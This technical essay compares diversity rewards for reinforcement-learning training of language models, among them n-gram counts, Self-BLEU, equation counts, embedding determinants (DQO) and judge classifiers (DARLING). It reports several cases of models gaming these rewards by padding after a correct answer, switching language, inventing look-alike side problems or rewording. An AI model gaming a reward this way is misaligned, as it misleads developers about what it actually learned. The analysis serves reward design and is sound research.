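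Mathematical solutions have no running time to compare. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a strategy by its decisive reasoning move, the step that determines the form of the whole argument. They sorted human solutions to 80 competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, an online community, into 217 families of strategies. Each family applies to only one problem, because a label such as "casework" can describe different arguments on different problems.

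One of the problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, with one cube left over. In the first family of solutions, you stack all nine cubes and then remove the last one. Each tower of eight corresponds to exactly one stack of nine, so the answer is 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260. In the second family, you count the towers separately for a leftover red, blue or green cube and add the counts to get 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

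The researchers also put generating functions in the second family, reasoning that they only encode the same cases in algebra. They did the same with a GPT-5.4 solution that started from all 6,561 ways of coloring eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of some color. Lee and colleagues' definition, read literally, would probably separate these solutions, since generating functions are a different mathematical tool from listing cases.

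The same taxonomy is finer for another problem, which comes down to finding the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². Two of its solution families start with the solutions for 17 and extend each one to 17² by writing m = a + 17k and solving for k. The solver expands the fourth power by hand in one family and cites Hensel's lemma, a standard theorem for this kind of extension, in the other. The notes for the Hensel family list "direct quartic lifting" among its equivalents, so some solutions could reasonably go in either family.

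Human coders agreed on 93.3% of the labels in a sample of 30 problems. The coders had often given strategies different names, and the researchers matched up those names before measuring agreement. That step may have removed some of the disagreement about where one strategy ends and the next begins, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the 80% agreement in Lee and colleagues' study.

A list of known strategies also goes out of date. Yang and colleagues asked four models for several solutions to each problem and found 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human list. On a problem about repeated coin tosses, for example, one model used a symmetry argument that none of the human solutions contained. The outputs also led the researchers to revise a few of the existing strategy families. A reward based on the original list would be hard to game by rewording, but it would give no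 credit for the 50 new strategies, even though a diversity reward is meant to encourage such discoveries.

A language model can instead decide which solutions count as different in each new group. In early trials by Lee and colleagues, the model separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or an extra checking step. They rewrote its instructions so that it merges solutions whenever the distinction is ambiguous. Two solutions should usually go together if one sentence can explain why both methods work.

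The final judge and a second judge built on a different model each matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. The first matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed and 6 of the 16 on which they had disagreed, while the second matched 57 and 11. Two judges with the same overall score can therefore set different thresholds for what counts as a different solution. Jangra and Muresan similarly found that six judges of code disagreed mainly about how different two programs must be to count as distinct.

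Asking more people may not settle whether two solutions differ, either. Jangra and Muresan cite an earlier study of programs in which agreement between annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, once two programs were more than 500 edits apart. The human-written programs in Jangra and Muresan's own source collection differ by at least 1,800 edits on average.

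Splitting solutions too finely is probably a worse mistake in a reward than merging them, because the model can exploit it in every group. If the judge merges two different strategies, the model only misses a bonus it should have received. That is still a problem, especially when one of the strategies is rare, but it doesn't train the model to game the reward.

The right level also depends on what the variety is for. A teacher may want to see the pairing argument and the series formula as separate solutions because students learn something from each. A developer who plans to sample a model many times wants attempts that don't all fail together, and can test for that directly. The developer could run the experiment with equal-sized sets twice, once with broad categories and once with narrow ones. If spreading the solutions over the narrow categories doesn't improve accuracy further, the extra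 distinctions aren't worth rewarding.

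## Rewards based on word overlap and distinct equations

The diversity rewards that take the least compute use a short program instead of a second model. The program lists the word sequences or equations in each rollout and counts how many also appear in the other rollouts. Researchers first used most of these counts to describe a model's output, and the counts work reasonably well for that. But they are easy to game as training rewards, even when only correct solutions can earn them.

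### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the sum is 100" is a 4-gram. The simplest measure of diversity, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of words. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it on chatbots that tended to answer "I don't know" to everything. They divided by the total so that long sentences wouldn't score higher just for being long. When they added an older technique for producing varied replies, they got an early case of surface variation, with pairs such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

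Distinct-n gives one number for a whole set, whereas GRPO needs a score for each rollout. Li and colleagues (the 2025 team with the leather-wallet example, not the 2015 one) used this version:

4-gram score = (distinct 4-grams found only in this rollout) / (all 4-grams in this rollout)

The score is 0 if every 4-gram in the rollout also appears in another rollout of the group, and 1 if each one appears only once in the whole group.

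Another family of metrics starts from BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine translation matches a human one, the reference. In its usual form:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that the reference also contains. BP, a penalty for short translations, equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the translation's length and r is the reference's length.

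Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned BLEU into a diversity measure called Self-BLEU. They scored each generated text as the translation, with the other generated texts as references, and averaged the scores. A high Self-BLEU means low diversity, and they wanted to use it to detect generators that produce only a few very similar texts. Hu and colleagues reverse the scale in their training method, DIVER, where a rollout's textual diversity is the average of 1 − BLEU between it and each other rollout.

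This metric penalizes copies less because it compares rollouts in pairs. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) instead presents Self-BLEU with all the other texts as references at once. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is an exact copy of another and shares no 4-gram with the remaining six. Its diversity is 0 when measured against all the others at once, but (0 + 6 × 1)/7, or about 0.86, when averaged over pairs.

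BLEU's penalty for short texts also raises their reward here, because a lower BLEU now means a higher reward. If a rollout copies the first half of another word for word, every pₙ is 1 but BP is e^(1 − 2), or about 0.37. Its textual diversity relative to the rollout it copied is therefore 0.63.

### Counting equations

Hu and colleagues designed their second metric, equational diversity, to get closer to the reasoning in a mathematical solution:

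Equational diversity = (equations found in no other rollout) / (equations in this rollout)

A rollout without equations scores 0. The program finds equations by searching for the markers around formulas in LaTeX, the usual notation for typing mathematics. In a check on five responses, it found 87 of 95 equations. Hu and colleagues consider that accurate enough for a reward, which seems right. The bigger weakness is that it removes only exact duplicates, so S = 10000 and 10000 = S count as two equations.

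The three solutions to the odd-numbers problem show how the metrics behave. In the table, word counts exclude symbols and are case-insensitive, and each written-out calculation or definition counts as one equation.

| Solution | Unique 4-grams | 4-gram score | Textual diversity | Equational diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series formula | 11 of 19 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Reworded formula | 14 of 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
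| Growing square | 19 of 27 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Both word-based metrics give the reworded formula the maximum score. It shares no 4-gram with the other texts, so p₄ is 0, and BLEU is also 0 unless the program smooths the counts. Equational diversity doesn't distinguish the three, because no two of them contain the same equation.

### How padding raises the scores

Suppose a correct solution contains 200 4-grams, 60 of which appear in no other rollout. Its score is 60/200, or 0.30. If the model adds padding with 200 more 4-grams that no other rollout contains, the score rises to 260/400, or 0.65.

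Dividing by length doesn't prevent this. Extra text raises the score whenever it has a higher share of unique phrases than the solution, and almost any digression does, because solutions to the same problem share a lot of phrasing. The gains shrink as more text is added (a score of 0.90 would take 1,200 added 4-grams). A model can also raise its score by leaving things out. If it drops 100 of the 140 shared 4-grams, it scores 60/100, or 0.60, for a terser version of the same solution.

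Equations work the same way. A solution with 2 unique equations out of 10 scores 0.20. If the model adds 10 trivial rewrites that no other rollout contains, such as the same equations with their sides swapped, the score rises to 12/20, or 0.60.

A real second strategy can earn less than this. If two of eight rollouts draw the growing square and both write 100 × 100 = 10000, that equation doesn't count as unique for either. The 4-gram score has the same flaw, because a new strategy loses part of its bonus once a second rollout words it the same way. The model can recover the bonus by rewording.

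### Training with a 4-gram reward

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, trains a classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent. To test a 4-gram reward as a replacement for the classifier, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems. They multiplied the 4-gram score by the correctness reward, so wrong answers earned nothing.

The model often gamed the reward anyway, by switching language or by reflecting on the difficulty of the problem. In the paper's example, it solves a three-dimensional geometry problem, boxes its answer, 8, and keeps writing. It describes a step that felt fuzzy, lists what it learned, imagines a four-dimensional version, and rates the problem's difficulty for a school competition. Other rollouts are unlikely to contain the same phrases, and the answer stays correct because the added text comes after it.

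Multiplying by correctness doesn't discourage padding. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and seven score 0.30 while one scores 0.65 because of padding. DARLING subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the padded rollout gets an advantage of +0.31 and the others get −0.04 each. The update therefore reinforces the padding along with the solution.

On average, accuracy fell slightly and pass@128 rose slightly compared with plain GRPO, but the averages hide a difference between the benchmarks:

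| Benchmark | Problems | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, 4-gram | pass@128, GRPO | pass@128, 4-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 19.51% | 17.44% | 53.33% | 57.47% |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 7.14% | 6.95% | 26.72% | 32.35% |
| Brumo 2025 | 30 | 24.66% | 25.55% | 63.24% | 60.55% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 42.27% | 40.03% | 70.37% | 67.47% |
| Average | | 23.40% | 22.49% | 53.42% | 54.46% |

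The 4-gram reward's gains in pass@128 come from two 30-problem tests and amount to between one and two problems on each. On OlympiadBench, by far the largest set, the model solved about 20 fewer problems with this reward. There is therefore little evidence that the 4-gram reward helped, whereas the classifier reached averages of 26.91% and 61.04%.

Li and colleagues also tried the reward on open-ended prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model that scored quality. All runs in the next table leave out the division by the standard deviation, since leaving it out improved the results by itself. Quality is the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo's answers. The results for distinct answers come from NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that call for varied responses.

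| Training reward | Quality | Distinct 4-grams | Distinct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | 52.57% | 94.05% | 2.28 |
| Quality × 4-gram score | 53.82% | 95.63% | 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier | 55.15% | 96.04% | 5.49 |

The 4-gram reward helped somewhat here, since the number of distinct answers rose and quality did not suffer. But it recovered much less variety than the classifier did, and the model had given 5.28 distinct answers before this training. The share of distinct 4-grams differs little between the models that gave 3.59 and 5.49 distinct answers. NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human labels as DARLING's, which probably inflates DARLING's score somewhat.

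One fix is to ignore everything after the boxed answer. That would stop the padding in the printed example, but not a change of language or a digression in the middle of the solution. Hu and colleagues tested a related approach, computing diversity on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens, and got the best performance from complete responses. But their responses typically ran to 1,600–1,800 tokens, so these limits cut off much of the solution itself, and the result isn't evidence against removing only what follows the answer.

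### Better results with DIVER

Hu and colleagues got better results from the same kind of metric. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and also gave the bonus only to correct rollouts. Their baseline was a version of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update.

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks from other fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 40.7 | 55.2 |
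| Textual diversity | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| Equational diversity | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| Both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

It isn't clear why a word-based reward helped here and not in the 4-gram experiment. The experiments differ in their models, metrics and size of incentive. Hu and colleagues cap the diversity score at 0.65 and start with a weight of 0.1, so a correct rollout can gain at most 0.065 on top of a reward of 1. In the 4-gram experiment, padding could more than double the reward. When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO cancels the effect of the small weight, but the cap still limits the incentive to pad because padding adds no reward once the score reaches 0.65.

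Better accuracy also doesn't show that the model learned more strategies. The baseline, which had no diversity reward, scored higher than DIVER on both of DIVER's own diversity metrics (0.81 against 0.70 for text and 0.58 against 0.48 for equations), but solved fewer problems with one attempt and with eight. Hu and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture differences in meaning because they rank four training methods in the same order as embedding similarity does. But I'd expect the same agreement if the metrics and embedding similarity were all responding to wording. Lee and colleagues also found that DIVER kept its measured diversity while the model covered fewer strategies.

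### Why a good description can be a bad reward

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested twelve metrics on sets of four sentences that had to use given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and its preferences matched those of human annotators 80.6% of the time. A version of Self-BLEU that counts sequences of up to three words agreed with GPT-4o on only 48% to 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

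That average combines two different results. When both sets consisted of sensible sentences, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 67% to 74% of the time. When both were nonsensical or scrambled, agreement fell to between 28% and 40%, well below chance. The diversity scores, on a scale where 100 means no overlap, explain the drop. Ordinary sets correctly averaged higher (79.5) than sets made of two sentences and their paraphrases (64.2), but sets with the words of each sentence randomly shuffled averaged 96.8.

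Self-BLEU works passably as a measure of diversity in normal writing, but it gives its best scores to text nobody wants. Someone who only uses it to evaluate a model may never see such text. Training, however, pushes the model toward whatever scores best, so the model can end up producing text for which the metric doesn't work.

Fluent text can also score high on these metrics without varying in content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested n-gram metrics on sets of responses that crowd workers had written with very varied wording. Some sets also varied in content, while others repeated the same content, and the metrics gave both kinds nearly the maximum score. A model that has learned to paraphrase produces sets that repeat the same content in different words.

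### The case for counting

These metrics still have advantages. They need no second model, which would have to be trained and could be fooled. They also add little training time. Training with DIVER took 29.75 hours, about 5% longer than the 28.46 hours for its baseline. The number of BLEU comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, but a group of eight needs only 56. A developer can also list exactly which phrases or equations earned a rollout its bonus, and would notice fairly quickly if they were all comments on competition difficulty.

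Some of the flaws come from how a reward combines the counts, and a designer can avoid them. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for chatbots that play characters. It measures the overlap in two-character sequences between each sentence of a reply and each sentence the character has already produced, and the reply fails if any pair's overlap exceeds 0.4. Padding can't help, because an extra sentence can raise the highest overlap but never lower it. The model also gains nothing by differing more than the threshold requires. It can still pass by rewording what it said before, but that is acceptable here because the reward is meant to stop repetitive phrasing.

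*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines its diversity reward with separate penalties for length, language and formatting, which cover much of what went wrong in the 4-gram experiment. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses lexical and semantic diversity metrics only for evaluation, because a model could hack them if they were part of the reward.

### When varied wording is the goal

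Whether rewording counts as gaming depends on what the developer wants. In *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026) wanted a richer vocabulary in translations of novels, where ordinary fine-tuning tends to favor safe, common words. For that goal, a translation that says the same thing in different words is a success.

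They tried two diversity rewards. One was 1 minus the average BLEU with the other translations in the group, as in DIVER. The other measured how much a translation adds to its group's distinct-2 score, D:

Reward = 0.5 + 5 × (D with this translation − D without it), limited to the range 0 to 1

If D is 0.40 with a translation and 0.36 without it, the reward is 0.70. Diversity made up 0.2 of the total weight, and two measures of translation quality made up 0.7.

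Even with this goal, the model gamed the reward in early runs by making its translations much longer, and quality fell. To discourage this, the researchers gave the remaining 0.1 of the weight to a penalty of |ln(length / reference length)|, capped at 2, so a translation twice as long as the reference gets the same penalty as one half as long. This penalty suits translation because the reference provides a target length. Mathematical solutions have no such target, since one valid method may take three times as many lines as another.

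The cleanest test replaced the BLEU-based diversity reward with a constant zero and left everything else the same. In German-to-English translation, the diversity reward raised a measure of vocabulary range from 113.7 to 127.1 and lowered BLEU against the human translation from 28.45 to 27.62, with almost no change in the other quality scores. The far larger apparent gains into Turkish are hard to trust, because each result comes from a single run and the results vary erratically with the weight on the diversity reward. The same measure was 133 at a weight of 0.1, 1,086 at 0.2, 182 at 0.3 and 958 at 0.6. At 0.6, BLEU also fell from 9.04 to 3.34, because the model was choosing varied Turkish words that no longer matched the source well.

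## Rewards based on embedding distance

A word-overlap metric rates "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" as almost completely different, but their embeddings should be close together. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a reward based on embeddings should reward rewording less. Models have gamed these rewards too, mostly by adding text about other topics.

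### From texts to distances

According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), developers usually build these networks by training a pretrained language model on pairs of related texts. The training moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of dissimilar texts farther apart.

A list of numbers can be drawn as an arrow, or vector, and two texts are similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this:

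cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. If embeddings had only two entries, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2. The simplest reward for a rollout is its average cosine distance from the rest of its group.

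In principle, embedding distance should be harder to game than 4-gram measures, because replacing words with synonyms can change every 4-gram in a solution but should barely move its embedding. In Lee and colleagues' paraphrase test, though, light rewriting was enough to make cosine distance misleading.

### How DQO turns similarity into volume

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which scores each prompt's responses as a group instead of averaging distances. The model writes a few responses to each prompt (four by default), and a small general-purpose encoder converts each one into a vector of length 1.

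DQO then builds a similarity matrix, L, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of vectors i and j. Because the vectors have length 1, each entry is a cosine similarity, and the diagonal consists of ones. For two responses with similarity s:

L = [1, s; s, 1], so det(L) = 1 − s²

The determinant, det(L), is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span, which is a parallelogram for two vectors and a slanted box for three. If two responses are identical, the shape is flat and det(L) is zero.

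The training objective is the sum of the responses' quality rewards plus α × log det(L), where α sets the weight of diversity. In the derivation by Chen and colleagues, a higher reward also makes a response's vector longer, so a group spans a large volume if its responses are both good and different. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) likewise represents meaning as a vector's direction and quality as its length.

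When responses are nearly identical, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity and outweighs the quality rewards. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix, I, which turns each 1 on the diagonal into a 2. For two responses, the determinant becomes 4 − s².

| Similarity s | det(L) | log det(L) | det(L + I) | log det(L + I) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (identical) | 0 | −∞ | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | −2.33 | 3.0975 | 1.13 |
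| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 3.75 | 1.32 |
| 0 (right angle) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.39 |

Lowering the similarity from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the diversity term by 2.04 without the identity matrix but by only 0.19 with it, so the identity matrix also makes the incentive to differ about ten times weaker. This mattered in an experiment on instruction following. When the researchers added only a tenth of the identity matrix, the share of distinct 4-grams rose from 69% to 96%, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

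The determinant is still one number for the whole group, and it doesn't identify which response added the variety. DQO solves this by leaving out one response at a time:

diversity term for response i = log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

L₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without response i. Suppose responses A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them. For all three, det(L + I) is 5.67. Removing C lowers it to 3.10, so C's term is log(5.67/3.10), or 0.60. Removing either A or B instead gives 3.75, so their terms are 0.41 each. With vectors of length 1, no response can get more than log 2, or about 0.69, however unusual it is.

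Chen and colleagues introduced this term to make the updates less noisy. Such a term is also useful because GRPO cancels any bonus that the whole group shares, as Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*.

### Why average distance can reward two clusters

The determinant also addresses a weakness of average pairwise distance, which can be high when the responses form two tight clusters far apart. Suppose a model recommends cities, and its texts about cities A and B have a similarity of 0.2, while its text about city C has a similarity of 0.6 with both.

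| Group of four | Average cosine distance | det(L + I) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, B, B | 0.53 | 8.84 |
| A, A, B, C | 0.47 | 9.61 |

Replacing one copy of B with C adds a third city, but it lowers the average distance because C is fairly close to the other two. A reward based on the average would therefore train the model to drop C. But the determinant rises, because C points in a new direction and a second copy of B doesn't.

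Chen and colleagues tested this by training a model to recommend a city and give a short reason. They trained it in three ways and sampled each version 100 times.

| Training | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO, no diversity reward | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| DQO with average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| DQO with the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

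When the reward was average distance, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations, as expected from the cluster argument. This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the counts don't show how far apart the embeddings for New Orleans and Asheville were. Rewarding the determinant instead raised the number of cities from four to eleven, but three of them still made up 86% of the recommendations.

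The determinant only partly solves the problem of rewarding varied strategies, because it changes how the reward combines the similarities but not the encoder that produces them. If the encoder gives four paraphrases of one solution different directions, they will still span a large volume and receive a high reward.

### Gaming on GSM8K

DQO failed most clearly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Chen and colleagues first combined the diversity term with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then write irrelevant text.

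In their example, Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins, and the model has to find the total. It subtracts 30 from 70 to get 40 silver coins, adds the 70 gold coins and gives the correct answer, 110. It then starts on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of 5¹ + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵.

A rough calculation shows how much this can raise the reward. Suppose the encoder treats a text as the average of its parts, and two rollouts contain the same solution. Each rollout then adds a passage as long as the solution, on a different unrelated topic. If the embeddings of the solution and the two passages are all at right angles to one another, the similarity between the rollouts falls from 1 to 0.5. Their determinant rises from 3 to 3.75, three quarters of the largest possible gain, even though both rollouts still use the same method.

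The researchers then tried to make irrelevant text worthless by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response. The model got around this by adding text that resembled the problem. In one example, the problem is to find the total hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks at the office over five days. The model correctly answers 5, then invents and solves a problem about how long Bobby must walk his dog, which is on a diet. The new problem uses Bobby's name and the same kind of arithmetic as the prompt, but it contributes nothing to the solution.

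Chen and colleagues concluded that an outcome-only reward is inherently open to this kind of gaming when combined with another objective. They switched to a reward model that scores the quality of the whole text, so padding after the answer can lower the score, and they report that the gaming did not occur with it. They acknowledge that this limits DQO on reasoning tasks, where developers often have only an outcome reward. They also note that the method depends on embedding quality.

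A reward model has less reason to penalize rewording, since a fluent paraphrase is as good a response as the original. The results on GSM8K leave plenty of room for that kind of variation:

| Training | Distinct 4-grams | pass@1 | pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 32% | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GRPO with a bonus for less predictable tokens | 38% | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| DQO | 42% | 76.3 | 91.2 |

On GSM8K, DQO raised pass@10 by 3.3 points with little drop in pass@1. A bonus for less predictable tokens, which uses no embeddings, did slightly better on both, so the gain isn't evidence that measuring meaning helped. Few GSM8K problems have several workable strategies, so most of the added variety was probably superficial.

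GPT-4o-mini compared the two models' answers and scored DQO 0.5 for diversity and GRPO 0.2. It described DQO's range of strategies as broader, but its examples were phrases such as "Let's denote the total number", which vary the presentation. Lee and colleagues found that, on harder problems, DQO-trained models covered fewer strategies than the model they started from.

### Dividing the reward by similarity

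A different team, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, uses embedding similarity to shrink the rewards of rollouts that resemble the rest of the group:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + sum of cosine similarities to the other rollouts)

Suppose four correct rollouts each have a reward of 1. Three have similarities of 0.95 with one another, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them. The three similar rollouts get 1/3.4, or 0.29, and the fourth gets 1/2.5, or 0.40.

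The sum of similarities is meant to estimate how often the model already writes solutions of that kind. Dividing by it should make rare and common kinds of correct solution count about equally in training. This works for strategies only if the rollouts with similar embeddings are the ones that use the same strategy. The formula also has the cluster problem, because when rewards are equal, it ranks the rollouts in a group exactly as average cosine distance does.

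With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adjustment raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% with GRPO alone to 56.7%. Almost all of that gain comes from two small competition sets, where it amounts to about three problems. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on the 500-problem set and didn't change on the other two. Adding the adjustment to a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation raised the average from 56.0% to 58.2%.

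Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tried a determinant in place of the sum, and the averages hardly changed (56.8% and 58.0%). They prefer the sum because it is over 35 times faster, but speed is a weak reason to choose between them at this group size, since the determinant took only 1.6 milliseconds per prompt and a training step took about 90 seconds.

The paper's main example of diverse reasoning shows how easily a difference in style can be mistaken for a difference in strategy. It compares two correct solutions to a problem about a sequence. One reads like someone thinking out loud, with self-corrections such as "Wait, actually", while the other sets up notation and checks the calculations at the end. The paper describes this as a profound difference in meaning. Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, object that the paper's examples differ largely in style and voice, while the underlying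 method stays the same. They also note that the paper reports only pass@1, which doesn't show whether the adjustment helps when someone samples a model many times.

### Why one vector mixes topic, style and method

An encoder represents each solution as a single vector, so topic, style and method all affect the same few hundred numbers. Solutions to the same problem share a topic, so the distances between them reflect tone, notation, length and method together. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* distinguishes variation in meaning, surface form and tone, and for code also in the algorithm, but cosine distance combines all of these into one number.

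The method may also take up very little of the text, as in the growing-square solution, and a real rollout can run to thousands of words. Some encoders can't process that much text and typically cut off the end of a long solution. Chen, Zhu and colleagues chose one that accepts 8,192 tokens.

Lee and colleagues tested how often three metrics gave a larger distance to a pair of solutions with different strategies than to a pair with the same strategy. Cosine distance between embeddings did worst on solutions from all three models, and counting short word sequences did best on solutions from two of them. The researchers also tried encoders built for code, because few encoders for mathematics accept long texts, but these had the same difficulty detecting a third or fourth strategy.

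*Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) found that leading encoders tend to group mathematical statements by the subfield they are phrased in, even when statements from different subfields are equivalent. This is partly useful for a diversity reward, because a geometric solution would probably have an embedding far from that of an algebraic one. But a model could also earn a bonus by restating an algebraic argument in geometric vocabulary.

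### Encoders that look for the method

One simple fix is to use an encoder that accepts instructions and specify what it should represent. Duan and Thomson instructed theirs to represent the solution strategy and ignore tone, wording, notation, length and formatting. They used it only to evaluate their models, and it didn't fully work even for that. On one problem, every GRPO solution and most solutions from their own method treated the function geometrically as part of a circle. The GRPO solutions still formed a much tighter cluster, which Duan and Thomson attribute to the very similar phrasing of those solutions.

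The overall results show the same gap. On MATH problems, the average distance between correct solutions was about 0.09 to 0.14 with the paper's method, roughly double the 0.05 to 0.07 with GRPO, but a language-model judge counted only 0.25 more solution methods per problem.

Other researchers have changed how the encoder is trained. Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies*, used data from an algebra game for seventh-grade students. A student might turn 11 + 55 + y + 89 + 45 into 100 + y + 100 by adding 11 and 89, then 55 and 45. The researchers embedded the expression after each step and subtracted the embedding of the previous expression. This largely cancels out what the two expressions have in common and leaves a description of the change. They then trained a second network on 81,306 such sequences to place similar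 solution paths close together.

This is closer to what a diversity reward needs, because it compares what the solver did at each step. But the game records every step as a clean expression, while a language model's rollout mixes algebra with prose, false starts and checks. Someone would first have to extract the steps from the rollout, and a model could game the extraction.

*InsightEmb* (2026) trains an encoder to match mathematics problems, with or without a solution attached, to general advice. A piece of advice counts as a match only if adding it to the prompt raised the model's success rate on that problem. The training signal therefore depends on what helps solve a problem, not just on shared vocabulary. However, the encoder is meant to retrieve useful advice, and two different methods might benefit from the same advice.

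Like the word-overlap metrics, any of these encoders would face a harder test as a training reward than as a measurement.

A designer who can list the relevant differences in advance doesn't need a text encoder. Fu and colleagues trained a model to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. They described each attempt by the locations the model visited, and rewarded distance between those descriptions. Rewording its reasoning doesn't increase the model's reward unless it also visits different locations. Location diversity rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. The model could have gamed this reward by visiting irrelevant locations, but the average attempt grew only from 9.2 to 9.7 steps.

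The variety was also useful. On tasks with more than one known solution, the trained model did 8.3 percentage points better when users restricted which locations it could use, and 7.5 points better when something in the environment changed. A simulation records where the model went, but a mathematical solution has no such record of its method, so identifying the method requires reading the text.

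## Rewards based on classifiers and language-model judges

A classifier or a language-model judge can label two solutions as using the same method or different ones. If the reward depends only on that label, rewording a solution raises the reward only if it changes the label. Models trained this way have mostly become more accurate, including on pass@k at large k. It is much less clear that they use more strategies, because a model can also earn the reward by writing solutions that use the same method but that the judge labels as different.

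### DARLING's classifier

Li and colleagues trained two classifiers for DARLING, one for open-ended prompts and one for mathematics.

For each of 1,100 prompts, the NoveltyBench team had asked annotators whether two responses meant the same thing. Li and colleagues trained the open-ended classifier, a small language model, on 1,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the annotators on 78% of the other 100. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse on the same 100 pairs, so a bigger general-purpose model isn't necessarily a better judge.

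The researchers trained the mathematics classifier on labels from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected solutions from eight models and asked Llama whether the two solutions in each pair used different strategies. The classifier matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples, but this doesn't establish that the labels were correct. Llama's instructions also defined "different" broadly, so that two solutions with the same general approach counted as different if they differed meaningfully in a crucial intermediate step. Two solutions that both use a discriminant but handle the algebra differently could therefore count as different strategies, although Lee and colleagues treat such a pair as one strategy.

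A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs. If these accuracies carry over to training, the classifier gets about six pairs wrong in an open-ended group and about three in a mathematics group. Random errors mostly add noise, which averages out over many updates. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model can learn to write text that causes them.

The classifier's decisions sort each group into clusters, and a rollout earns:

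reward = correctness or quality × (rollouts in other clusters) / (group size − 1)

Suppose all eight rollouts solve the odd-numbers problem, seven with the series formula and one with the growing square. The growing-square solution earns 7/7, or 1, and each of the others earns 1/7, or 0.14. If all eight use the series formula, they all earn zero. This does no harm when all eight are correct, since their advantages would be zero anyway. But if four are correct and four contain a slip, the model can't learn from the group's rewards which ones were right. A classifier that more readily counts solutions as different makes such groups rarer.

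The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 mathematics problems. These are averages over four competition benchmarks:

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, DARLING | pass@128, untrained | pass@128, GRPO | pass@128, DARLING |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 23.4% | 26.9% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 32.2% | 36.1% | 55.3% | 60.0% | 70.2% |

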